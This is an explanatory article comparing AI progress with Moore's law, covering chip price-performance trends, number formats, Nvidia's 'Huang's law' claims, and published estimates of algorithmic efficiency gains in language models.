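# AI progress and Moore's law: how chip and software gains combine, and why some software needs the newest chips

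## What Moore's law says and what is being compared with it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and for half a century computers became faster and cheaper largely because manufacturers kept fitting more of these switches onto a piece of silicon. Artificial intelligence runs on these chips and benefits when they improve. It also benefits when programmers find a way to reach the same result with less calculation, and the two gains multiply. If a new chip does twice as many calculations per dollar and a new method needs half as many, the same work costs a quarter of what it did before.

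People make two claims about how chip and software gains combine. The first is that together they improve AI faster than Moore's law improved ordinary computing. The second is that they make older chips obsolete sooner, because some AI software runs, or runs well, only on the newest chips. Whether the second claim is true depends on which chips the software helps. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as an old one. If new software triples the speed of both (a general software gain), the new chip is still twice as fast. If it triples the speed of the new chip alone (a chip-tied gain), the new chip becomes six times as fast as the old one, so the old chip compares much worse even though it hasn't changed.

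Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a well-known statement of the first claim in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months". His evidence was that the price of a token, the word or piece of a word by which AI companies bill for text, fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. Spread over eighteen months, this is a fall of about 28-fold a year, much faster than the tenfold he claimed. However, the example compares only two products from one seller, and a price can drop because the seller accepts a smaller profit. The section "Whether chips and software together outpace Moore's law" covers broader price measurements.

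### Converting a doubling time into a yearly factor

Altman gave one rate as growth per year and the other as a doubling time, which makes them hard to compare directly. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(n/T) over n years. Doubling every eighteen months (T = 1.5) therefore means growing by a factor of 1.59 a year, and doubling every two years means a factor of 1.41. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every log 2 / log g years, so tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 0.30 years, or 3.6 months.

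When two gains multiply, their doubling rates add. If chips gain half a doubling a year and software gains one, the combined gain is one and a half doublings a year, or one doubling every eight months. The same arithmetic explains most of the history of Moore's law, including the eighteen-month doubling time.

### How two years became eighteen months

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he started with cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each costs less. But every added component is another chance for a defect to ruin the whole chip, so past a certain point the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at about 50 components per chip.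 That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he extrapolated the trend for a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975. He had only five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short account of the prediction.

The trend held anyway, and ten years later Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had doubled every year since 1959, and those sixteen doublings amounted to a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", which meant arranging components so that less silicon was wasted. Moore thought this source of growth was nearly exhausted, with room for perhaps another factor of four. Without it, he expected complexity to double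 every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore's two-year figure was partly a matter of rounding. Cleverness had supplied between six and seven of the sixteen doublings, and without it the number of components would have doubled about every 21 months. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he had rounded the share due to cleverness up to half for simplicity. He also predicted the slowdown too late, because he expected a very dense type of memory that Intel was developing, the charge-coupled device, to sustain annual doubling for five more years. Radiation from the chip's own packaging turned out to wipe stored data, so Intel gave up on the product and the doubling slowed immediately.

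The eighteen-month figure came from David House, an Intel executive who concluded from the 1975 revision that computer performance, as distinct from the number of transistors, would double every eighteen months, according to Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*. He reasoned that shrinking transistors improves performance both because a chip can hold more of them and because each one switches faster. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had worked out the rules for this in 1974. Under these rules, a transistor with half the dimensions switches about twice as fast, while the power drawn per unit of area stays the same.

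The eighteen-month figure can be reconstructed, though House may have calculated it differently. Transistor counts that double every two years grow by half a doubling a year, while performance that doubles every eighteen months grows by two thirds of a doubling a year. The difference is one sixth of a doubling a year, so each transistor's speed has to double every six years. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, said that chip features had historically halved in size about every six years, which under Dennard's rules doubles transistor speed over the same period.

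Moore denied giving the eighteen-month figure in the same speech: "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years." He had plotted the performance of Intel's processors since 1971 and found that it grew about 50 percent a year, doubling about every 20 months, which was slightly slower than House had predicted. A bigger problem arose in the mid-2000s, when Dennard's rules stopped holding. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers could no longer raise their speed without overheating the chip. The eighteen-month version therefore describes a period that ended about twenty years ago, though people still use the phrase.

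The two-year version has also become less accurate. In 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said the pace was closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). Pat Gelsinger, who later held the same post, said it was closer to three, according to EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*, though he seems to have meant only the manufacturing process. Fortune (2024) concluded that the law, strictly speaking, no longer holds. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) still defines it as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

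| Version | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore, 1965) | 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| Chip performance (House) | 18 months | 1.59 | 102 |
| Performance of Intel processors, 1971 to about 2003 (Moore) | 20 months | 1.52 | 64 |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| Intel's pace in 2015 (Krzanich) | 30 months | 1.32 | 16 |
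| Intel's later pace (Gelsinger) | 36 months | 1.26 | 10 |

Over a decade, House's version predicts about a hundredfold gain and Moore's predicts a 32-fold gain. A chip line that improves by 1.5 times a year beats Moore's version but falls short of House's, so whether it is "faster than Moore's law" depends on which version a writer chooses. Altman's tenfold a year is far above every rate in the table, so the choice hardly matters for his claim.

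Altman's comparison has a different weakness, because it compares a price, the cost of a given level of AI, with a rule about transistors or chip speed. The nearest counterpart for chips is the price of a single transistor. Moore estimated in 2003 that this price had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar over some 35 years. That is a five-millionfold drop, so the price halved about every 19 months. Altman's "18 months", which TechRadar called technically wrong as a statement of Moore's law, is therefore close to right for the price of transistors. If his tenfold figure is accurate, the price of a given level of AI is halving about five times as often.

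Companies' decisions influenced these rates. Moore described in 2006 how chip makers noticed that a new manufacturing process arrived every three years and moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of each other, so awareness of the trend sped it up. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, goes further and argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips, and promoted it widely because Intel depended on other firms for materials and machines. Keeping up with the trend also became more expensive. Moore said in 2006 that manufacturing equipment prices were rising exponentially and that capital costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue.

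### The vocabulary of AI chips

Fortune noted in 2024 that as growth in transistor counts slowed, companies found other ways to get more computing power, including better software and chips designed for particular tasks. AI is the most prominent of those tasks. An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a request. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's calculations.

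Nearly all of that work is matrix arithmetic, the multiplication and addition of large grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for this arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, first sold for drawing images) are the main example, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are another. A chip generation is a family of chips that share one design. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020, with the A100; Hopper in 2022, with the H100 and later the H200; and Blackwell in 2024, with the B200, the GB200 and later the GB300. Rubin follows in 2026. Chips usually reach customers in quantity some months after they are announced. With two years between generations, a chip line that doubled its speed with each one would match the two-year version of Moore's law.

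Engineers rate a chip by how many operations (additions or multiplications) it can perform per second. An A100 performs hundreds of trillions. Dividing this rating by the chip's purchase price gives its price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys. Both figures depend on the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros and ones) represent each number. Common formats use 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and 50 gigabytes at 4. Shorter numbers take less time to move and need smaller circuits to multiply, so a chip designed for them can perform more operations per second. They are also less precise. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, and a model whose numbers are rounded to fit may give worse answers. Comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed therefore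 overstates the improvement, because the new chip is working with shorter numbers.

The rating is also a maximum that real programs seldom reach, because the arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time while they wait for data. How close a program gets depends on its kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. One such operation is attention, the step in which a language model works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Rewriting a kernel to fetch data less often can let the same chip do more useful work. Serving software runs a finished model for many users at once and spreads their requests over the chips. Improvements to kernels or serving software give users faster or cheaper AI, and someone who sees only the price cannot distinguish them from improvements in hardware.

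### Four meanings of progress

Much of the disagreement about whether AI outpaces Moore's law comes from people measuring different things under the name of progress.

Chip speed is the narrowest of these measures and the closest to what House had in mind. It is the number of operations per second, or operations per second per dollar, so better software doesn't affect it. The next section, "How fast AI chips improve", gives measurements of it.

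Better software reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, such as a particular score on a test. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. If training a model to that level took a thousand units of computation with last year's methods and takes four hundred with this year's, algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5, regardless of the chip used. Researchers can similarly measure progress in running a model by counting the operations needed to produce an answer of a given quality.

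The price of a fixed result brings the two together, and it is what Altman was describing. In outline,

cost of a result = operations needed ÷ operations a dollar buys.

Better algorithms shrink the numerator, while better chips and kernels that run closer to a chip's rated speed increase the denominator. The customer's price also includes the seller's margin, so competition can lower prices for a while without any technical change. If a company sold below cost to win customers, the drop in price would look like very rapid progress.

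Capability at the frontier means what the best existing model can do, at whatever expense. This is the progress that most people notice, and unlike the other measures, it depends on how much money developers spend. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". "Intelligence" has no agreed unit, so this is a rule of thumb at best. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step. Suppose that in one year a dollar buys ten times as much effective computing as before, and developers also triple their budgets. Resources then grow thirtyfold, which is about 1.5 steps, one from cheaper computing and half from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing the next year, the frontier would advance a third more slowly, even though chips and algorithms were improving as fast as before.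 A run of impressive new models is therefore weak evidence of how fast chips and software are improving, unless the effect of spending is removed first.

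## How fast AI chips improve

Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, measures improvement in chips separately from growth in spending. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, calculated it for 24 chips using sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found that price-performance grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

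### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch counted each chip in proportion to the money that buyers spent on it. For every quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by their combined price:

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Here Σ is the sum over all 24 chips. A chip that offers excellent value hardly affects the result if few are sold. Google's TPU v6e, for example, did about two and a half times as much per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025, but it accounted for less than 3 percent of spending.

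"Performance" in this formula is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by bits keeps a switch to a smaller number format from looking like progress. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to a table of chip speeds by Epoch AI, and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip profiles by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip does about four times as many operations in the 4-bit format, but multiplying by the number of bits gives similar results, 35,200 for 16-bit and 36,000 for 4-bit.

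The estimate of 49 percent is quite uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Both popular versions of Moore's law, at 59 and 41 percent a year, fall inside it, so we can't tell from these data which version AI chips match, or whether they improve faster than either.

The interval is wide partly because most of the growth came in one jump. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year. Most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, whose price Epoch puts at $30,000 in 2023 and still $26,000 in 2025. Then Blackwell chips went from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to about four fifths a year later, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. By the end of 2025 most buyers had switched, and Epoch's quarterly figures imply that price-performance grew only 2 or 3 percent from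 the third quarter to the fourth. It is hard to fit a trend reliably to three years of data with only one change of chip generation. Comparing the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 percent a year, noticeably less than the fitted trend.

Some of the change also has causes other than better chips. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of spending in 2024 and almost none by late 2025, which raised average performance per dollar. Epoch also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but priced Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would raise the measured average even if no chip had improved.

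A comparison over a longer period gives nearly the same rate. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and by Epoch's measure it has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

However, multiplying by bits works less well for the GB300 than for the B200. Epoch's table lists the GB300's processor at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as the older GB200 and about 130 times the P100. The rest of the 200-fold gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia sped up without speeding up 16-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys about 24 times as much computing as a dollar spent on a P100 did, and the doubling time becomes two years. The correction also affects the three-year trend, because the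 GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter. Refitting Epoch's quarterly data using only the GB300's 16-bit speed gives growth of roughly 40 percent a year, which is also a doubling about every two years. A good part of the difference between 1.7 years and two years therefore depends on whether buyers can use 4-bit numbers.

### Speed per chip, energy and memory

Epoch has published several other growth rates, which differ in what they measure and how old their data are. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip grew 36 percent a year when the number format was fixed at 16 bits. This rate leaves out most of the gain from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch treats that gain as an additional improvement. Nvidia's first chip with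 tensor cores, the V100, did about 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2017. The GB300's processor does about 21 times as many, so 16-bit speed on tensor cores doubled about every 1.9 years.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Data | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, multiplied by bits | 1.7 years | 1.49 | 24 chips, sales 2023–2025 | 2026 |
| 32-bit operations per dollar | 2.5 years | 1.33 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2022 |
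| 32-bit operations per dollar, GPUs used in AI research | 2.1 years | 1.40 | 26 GPUs from the same set | 2022 |
| 16-bit operations per chip | 2.3 years | 1.36 | AI chips in Epoch's database | 2024 |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 2 years | 1.40 | Leading AI chips | 2024 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 years | 1.19 | 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 2023 |

Energy efficiency, the operations a chip performs per second for each watt of power, grew about as fast as price-performance. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, put the doubling time at two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also reports 40 percent annual growth but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because a quantity growing 40 percent a year doubles in 2.1 years. An older estimate for 32-bit arithmetic put the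 doubling time at three years.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed over the long run. A chip stores a model's weights in memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that bandwidth doubled every four years and arithmetic speed every 2.3. Bandwidth has grown faster in the latest generations. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's H100 at 3.35 terabytes a second and the B200, introduced two years later, at 8, which is 2.4 times as much. That comparison covers only one generation, so the faster growth may not continue.

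Headline comparisons of chips can mix number formats without disclosing it. *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100 of 2022 seventeen times the P100's computation per dollar, at six times the price. That would require about a hundred times as many operations per second, but at 16 bits the H100 does only 52 times as many. The seventeen probably comes from comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed, a ratio of 104. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain in computation per dollar is about ninefold. Over six years, that is a doubling roughly every two years rather than every eighteen months.

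### Huang's law

The best-known claim that AI chips outpace Moore's law has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the company's annual conference that its chips had sped up simulations of moving molecules 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law would have given a tenfold speedup. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of chips, traces the name "Huang's law" to press coverage of that speech. Huang was using House's version of Moore's law, since tenfold in five years is a doubling every eighteen months, whereas 25-fold is a doubling every thirteen months.

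Later writers applied the name to AI and to quite different rates. In the Wall Street Journal in 2020, Christopher Mims defined the law as chip performance for AI more than doubling every two years. His article also reported Nvidia's claim of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or a doubling every eleven months. In 2022, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs, found that 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, and concluded that Huang's law strongly overstated progress.

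Merritt reported in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that a single Nvidia chip had become 1,000 times faster at running AI models over a decade. In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credited a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. Because these factors multiply to 1,000, they are easiest to compare as doublings: about 4 from formats, 3.6 from instructions, 1.3 from manufacturing and 1 from sparsity, or about ten in all.

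**Number formats (16x).** Nvidia's chips moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Epoch's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so this change would make chips only four times faster. Dally's 16x makes sense if he was counting circuit area, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length. The section "Why some software works only on the newest chips" explains these circuits.

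**Complex instructions (12.5x).** A chip uses time and energy to read each instruction before it does any arithmetic. In 2012 the largest instruction on an Nvidia chip did one multiplication and one addition. Later chips gained an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results, and then ones that multiply whole matrices on tensor cores. Each instruction now does far more arithmetic, so the overhead of reading it matters less. Speeds on the H100 give some independent support for a gain of this size. Using its tensor cores with a 19-bit format is about seven times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the slightly shorter numbers account for only part of that speedup.

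**Manufacturing (2.5x).** Over the decade, Nvidia moved from what the industry calls a 28-nanometre process to what it calls a 5-nanometre one. Dally's factor for this looks low. According to Epoch's table, Nvidia's K20X of 2012 did 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits and the H100 did 67 trillion, a 17-fold gain without shorter numbers, tensor cores or sparsity. Some of that gain may come from larger chips that draw more power, but smaller transistors also made room for more circuits, including the tensor cores that Dally counted under instructions. The 2.5 reflects how Nvidia chose to divide the credit, and without smaller transistors it would have lost much more than that. These figures support the technology journalist Joel Hruska, who objected in 2020 that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law.

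**Sparsity (2x).** Many weights in a model are close to zero, and multiplying by them changes the answer very little. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's chips can skip some of these multiplications if a developer has first set the right weights to zero. Nvidia advertises up to twice the speed. Models without this preparation run no faster. Epoch's speed figures exclude sparsity.

The table below uses the rated speeds of Nvidia's chips to check its two totals. It always starts from the K20X's speed at 32 bits, that chip's fastest format, and counts the later chips in different ways. The A100's 16-bit speed and the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds come from Epoch's data. The A100's 8-bit figure assumes that halving the bits doubled its speed, and the last row assumes Nvidia's full twofold gain from sparsity.

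| How the newer chip's speed is counted | K20X to A100, 7.5 years | Doubling time | K20X to H100, 9.8 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 5x | 3.3 years | 17x | 2.4 years |
| Tensor cores, with both chips' speeds multiplied by bits | 40x | 1.4 years | 130x | 1.4 years |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 80x | 1.2 years | 250x | 1.2 years |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 160x | 1.0 years | 510x | 1.1 years |
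| 8-bit, tensor cores and sparsity | 320x | 0.9 years | 1,000x | 1.0 years |

The last row matches Nvidia's claims of 317-fold and 1,000-fold gains almost exactly, so Nvidia's arithmetic is correct. But Nvidia compares the old chip doing 32-bit work with the new one doing 8-bit work on a specially prepared model. In the first row, both chips do the same 32-bit work on ordinary circuits, and progress is slower than either version of Moore's law. That row understates how much the newer chips have improved in practice, though, because almost nobody buys an H100 to do 32-bit arithmetic on its ordinary circuits.

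Doubling every year gives ten doublings in a decade, while doubling every two years, the Moore's law rate, gives five. Dally attributes four of the ten doublings to number formats and one to sparsity, and removing them leaves exactly the Moore's law rate. By his figures, four fifths of the gap between the two rates comes from counting shorter numbers as speed. Multiplying speed by the number of bits gives a result in between, because it removes a factor of only 4 for the move from 32 bits to 8, while Dally credited formats with a factor of 16.

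If a model answers as well with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, its owner gets more answers per dollar, and that gain is as real as one from smaller transistors. But it is much harder to repeat. *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that common formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits, with little or no room to go further. At the rate Dally described, shorter numbers produced four doublings in ten years. Going from 8 bits to 4 and then to 2 would add only two more halvings, and a 2-bit number has just four possible values. The Chip Letter proposes a "weak form" of Huang's law, in which AI chips keep improving faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin. That seems about right for rated speed, although the evidence suggests that price-performance at a fixed format already doubles only about every two years.

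### Rated speed and real speed

All of these growth rates use peak speeds, which Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database of more than 180 chips takes from manufacturers' datasheets. According to *Trends in machine learning hardware*, developers achieve 20 to 70 percent of peak speed in training. A change within that range could offset the speed gain from a whole chip generation, or produce an equally large gain on the same chips.

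The gap is often larger when a language model answers requests, because reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights it is using from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with each. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing VC, says the chip performs one or two operations per byte, when it could perform two or three hundred in the time it takes to read that byte. The H100's specifications give a similar limit, since 990 trillion operations a second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes a second is about 300 operations per byte.

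Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read them all about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed, so comparing operations per second would show no improvement, but its faster memory, at 4.8 terabytes a second, raises the limit to about 69 tokens a second. Serving software reduces the problem by handling many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit.

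Serving AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps, puts even more strain on memory. The system has to store what the model has already read and often move it between chips, so in August 2026 SemiAnalysis called this work "inherently a systems problem". In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index, listed under its *AI chips*, that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of both increases came from companies buying more chips. But the capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit computing also grew about 1.8-fold (4.6 divided by 2.6), so peak speed understated recent progress for agents.

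Real speed can also rise without new hardware. According to The Decoder, Nvidia said in 2026 that its GB300 system ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, 2.7 times as fast on MLPerf, an industry speed test, as it had six months earlier. The chips were the same, and Nvidia attributed the whole gain to software. At Epoch's rate of 49 percent a year, price-performance would take about two and a half years to rise that much.

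## How fast the algorithms improve

Nvidia's reported 2.7-fold gain came from making the same chips do more useful operations per second. Algorithmic progress instead reduces the number of operations a task needs. Most measurements of it are for training. To measure it, researchers pick a level of performance, find how much computation developers needed to reach it in successive years, and fit a rate to the decline.

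Central estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 2 to 60 times a year, all faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Some of the variation between estimates is noise, but much of it arises because they measure different things. A good part of the measured progress seems to depend on developers using more computation every year.

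### Early measurements

In the best-known early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied how much computation later image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained newer models from public code until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test images, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the most efficient model, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law gives an 11-fold gain if the doubling time is two years and a 25-fold gain if it is eighteen months.

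The 44-fold gain combines a factor of 22 from fewer passes through the training images and a factor of 2 from less arithmetic on each pass. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from shorter number formats and better kernels, so their figure doesn't overlap with the chip improvements in the previous section.

The result is sensitive to small choices, though. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, which means the computation needed halved every six months. More generally, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the measured gain depends on the level of performance a researcher picks. An old model can reach an easy level with a little extra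 computation, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level, in which case nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

### A rate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided picking a single level by fitting one equation to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token in a text, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. They started from this form, which researchers call a scaling law:

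L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. Ho and colleagues mostly set E to zero, since they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. The fit determines the other constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the predictions improve.

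They then assumed that better algorithms make each weight and each token more effective every year, as if the model and its data had grown. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so the two effects multiply and their doubling rates add. If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, a given amount of computation would become twice as productive every 8.4 months.

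The study's estimate was a doubling time of 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 times a year down to 1.8. Even the slow end is faster than both popular versions of Moore's law. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a much wider range for the same study, 1.5 to 64 times a year, around a central estimate of about 3.

The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI, whose researchers made the estimate, now calls this assumption clearly false. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to computation, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates that progress if developers with poor algorithms compensate by using more computation. According to Epoch AI's review, Parker Whitfill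 argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

Nine years at roughly this rate gives the study's most quoted number, a 22,000-fold improvement between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, probably because nobody trained the older kinds of model with close to modern amounts of computation. They also warn that some innovations might do little for small models, so the number doesn't mean that a developer could now match a large old model with 22,000 times less computation.

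### The frontier and catching up with it

Newer estimates use tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding instead of text prediction. Most of these tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, much as a chess site can rate both players and puzzles. They related each model's capability to its training as follows:

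capability = k × log F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra computation raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, so that differences in capability came from computation alone. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of algorithmic progress raised capability as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

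Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it can greatly change the estimated rate. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of estimates is 1 to 50. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a rate meant to describe the whole industry. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

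The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year. By a rough estimate from the same equation, algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points a year if training computation had stayed constant. The rest came from larger training runs.

Catching up with an earlier frontier seems to go faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, measured this directly. It tracked the smallest amount of training computation that had so far been enough to reach each of a series of score levels on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell 16-fold a year at the median level, or nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored its Qwen2.5-72B, released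 seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation.

A developer that is catching up knows that the result is possible, and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of the model it learned from while using 3 percent of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. A leader has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation reduces the computation needed to match existing results but doesn't do much to advance the best models.

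The first model to reach a level also often uses more computation than it needs, which makes catching up look even faster. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to score 45 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less computation, a difference too large to come from a week of discoveries. The fitted rate for that level is 30,000 times a year, and leaving out Grok 3 still gives about 3,000. With so few models at each level, the median of 16 is a better guide than the average. MIRI's overall guess was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

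A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that its method overstates progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The smaller Qwen model, for instance, costs more to run than the larger one it beat, because it writes many more tokens per answer. Still, the critic's and MIRI's forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. The critic expected the computation needed for a given score to fall about 13-fold, and MIRI expected it to fall 20-fold.

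| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Matching AlexNet at recognising images | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Test scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | 2025 | Catching up with earlier test scores | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |

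Altman's tenfold claim in *Three Observations* was about the cost of a fixed level of AI, so the catch-up rate is the closest comparison. The frontier rate is the one to use for estimating how soon AI will be able to do something new.

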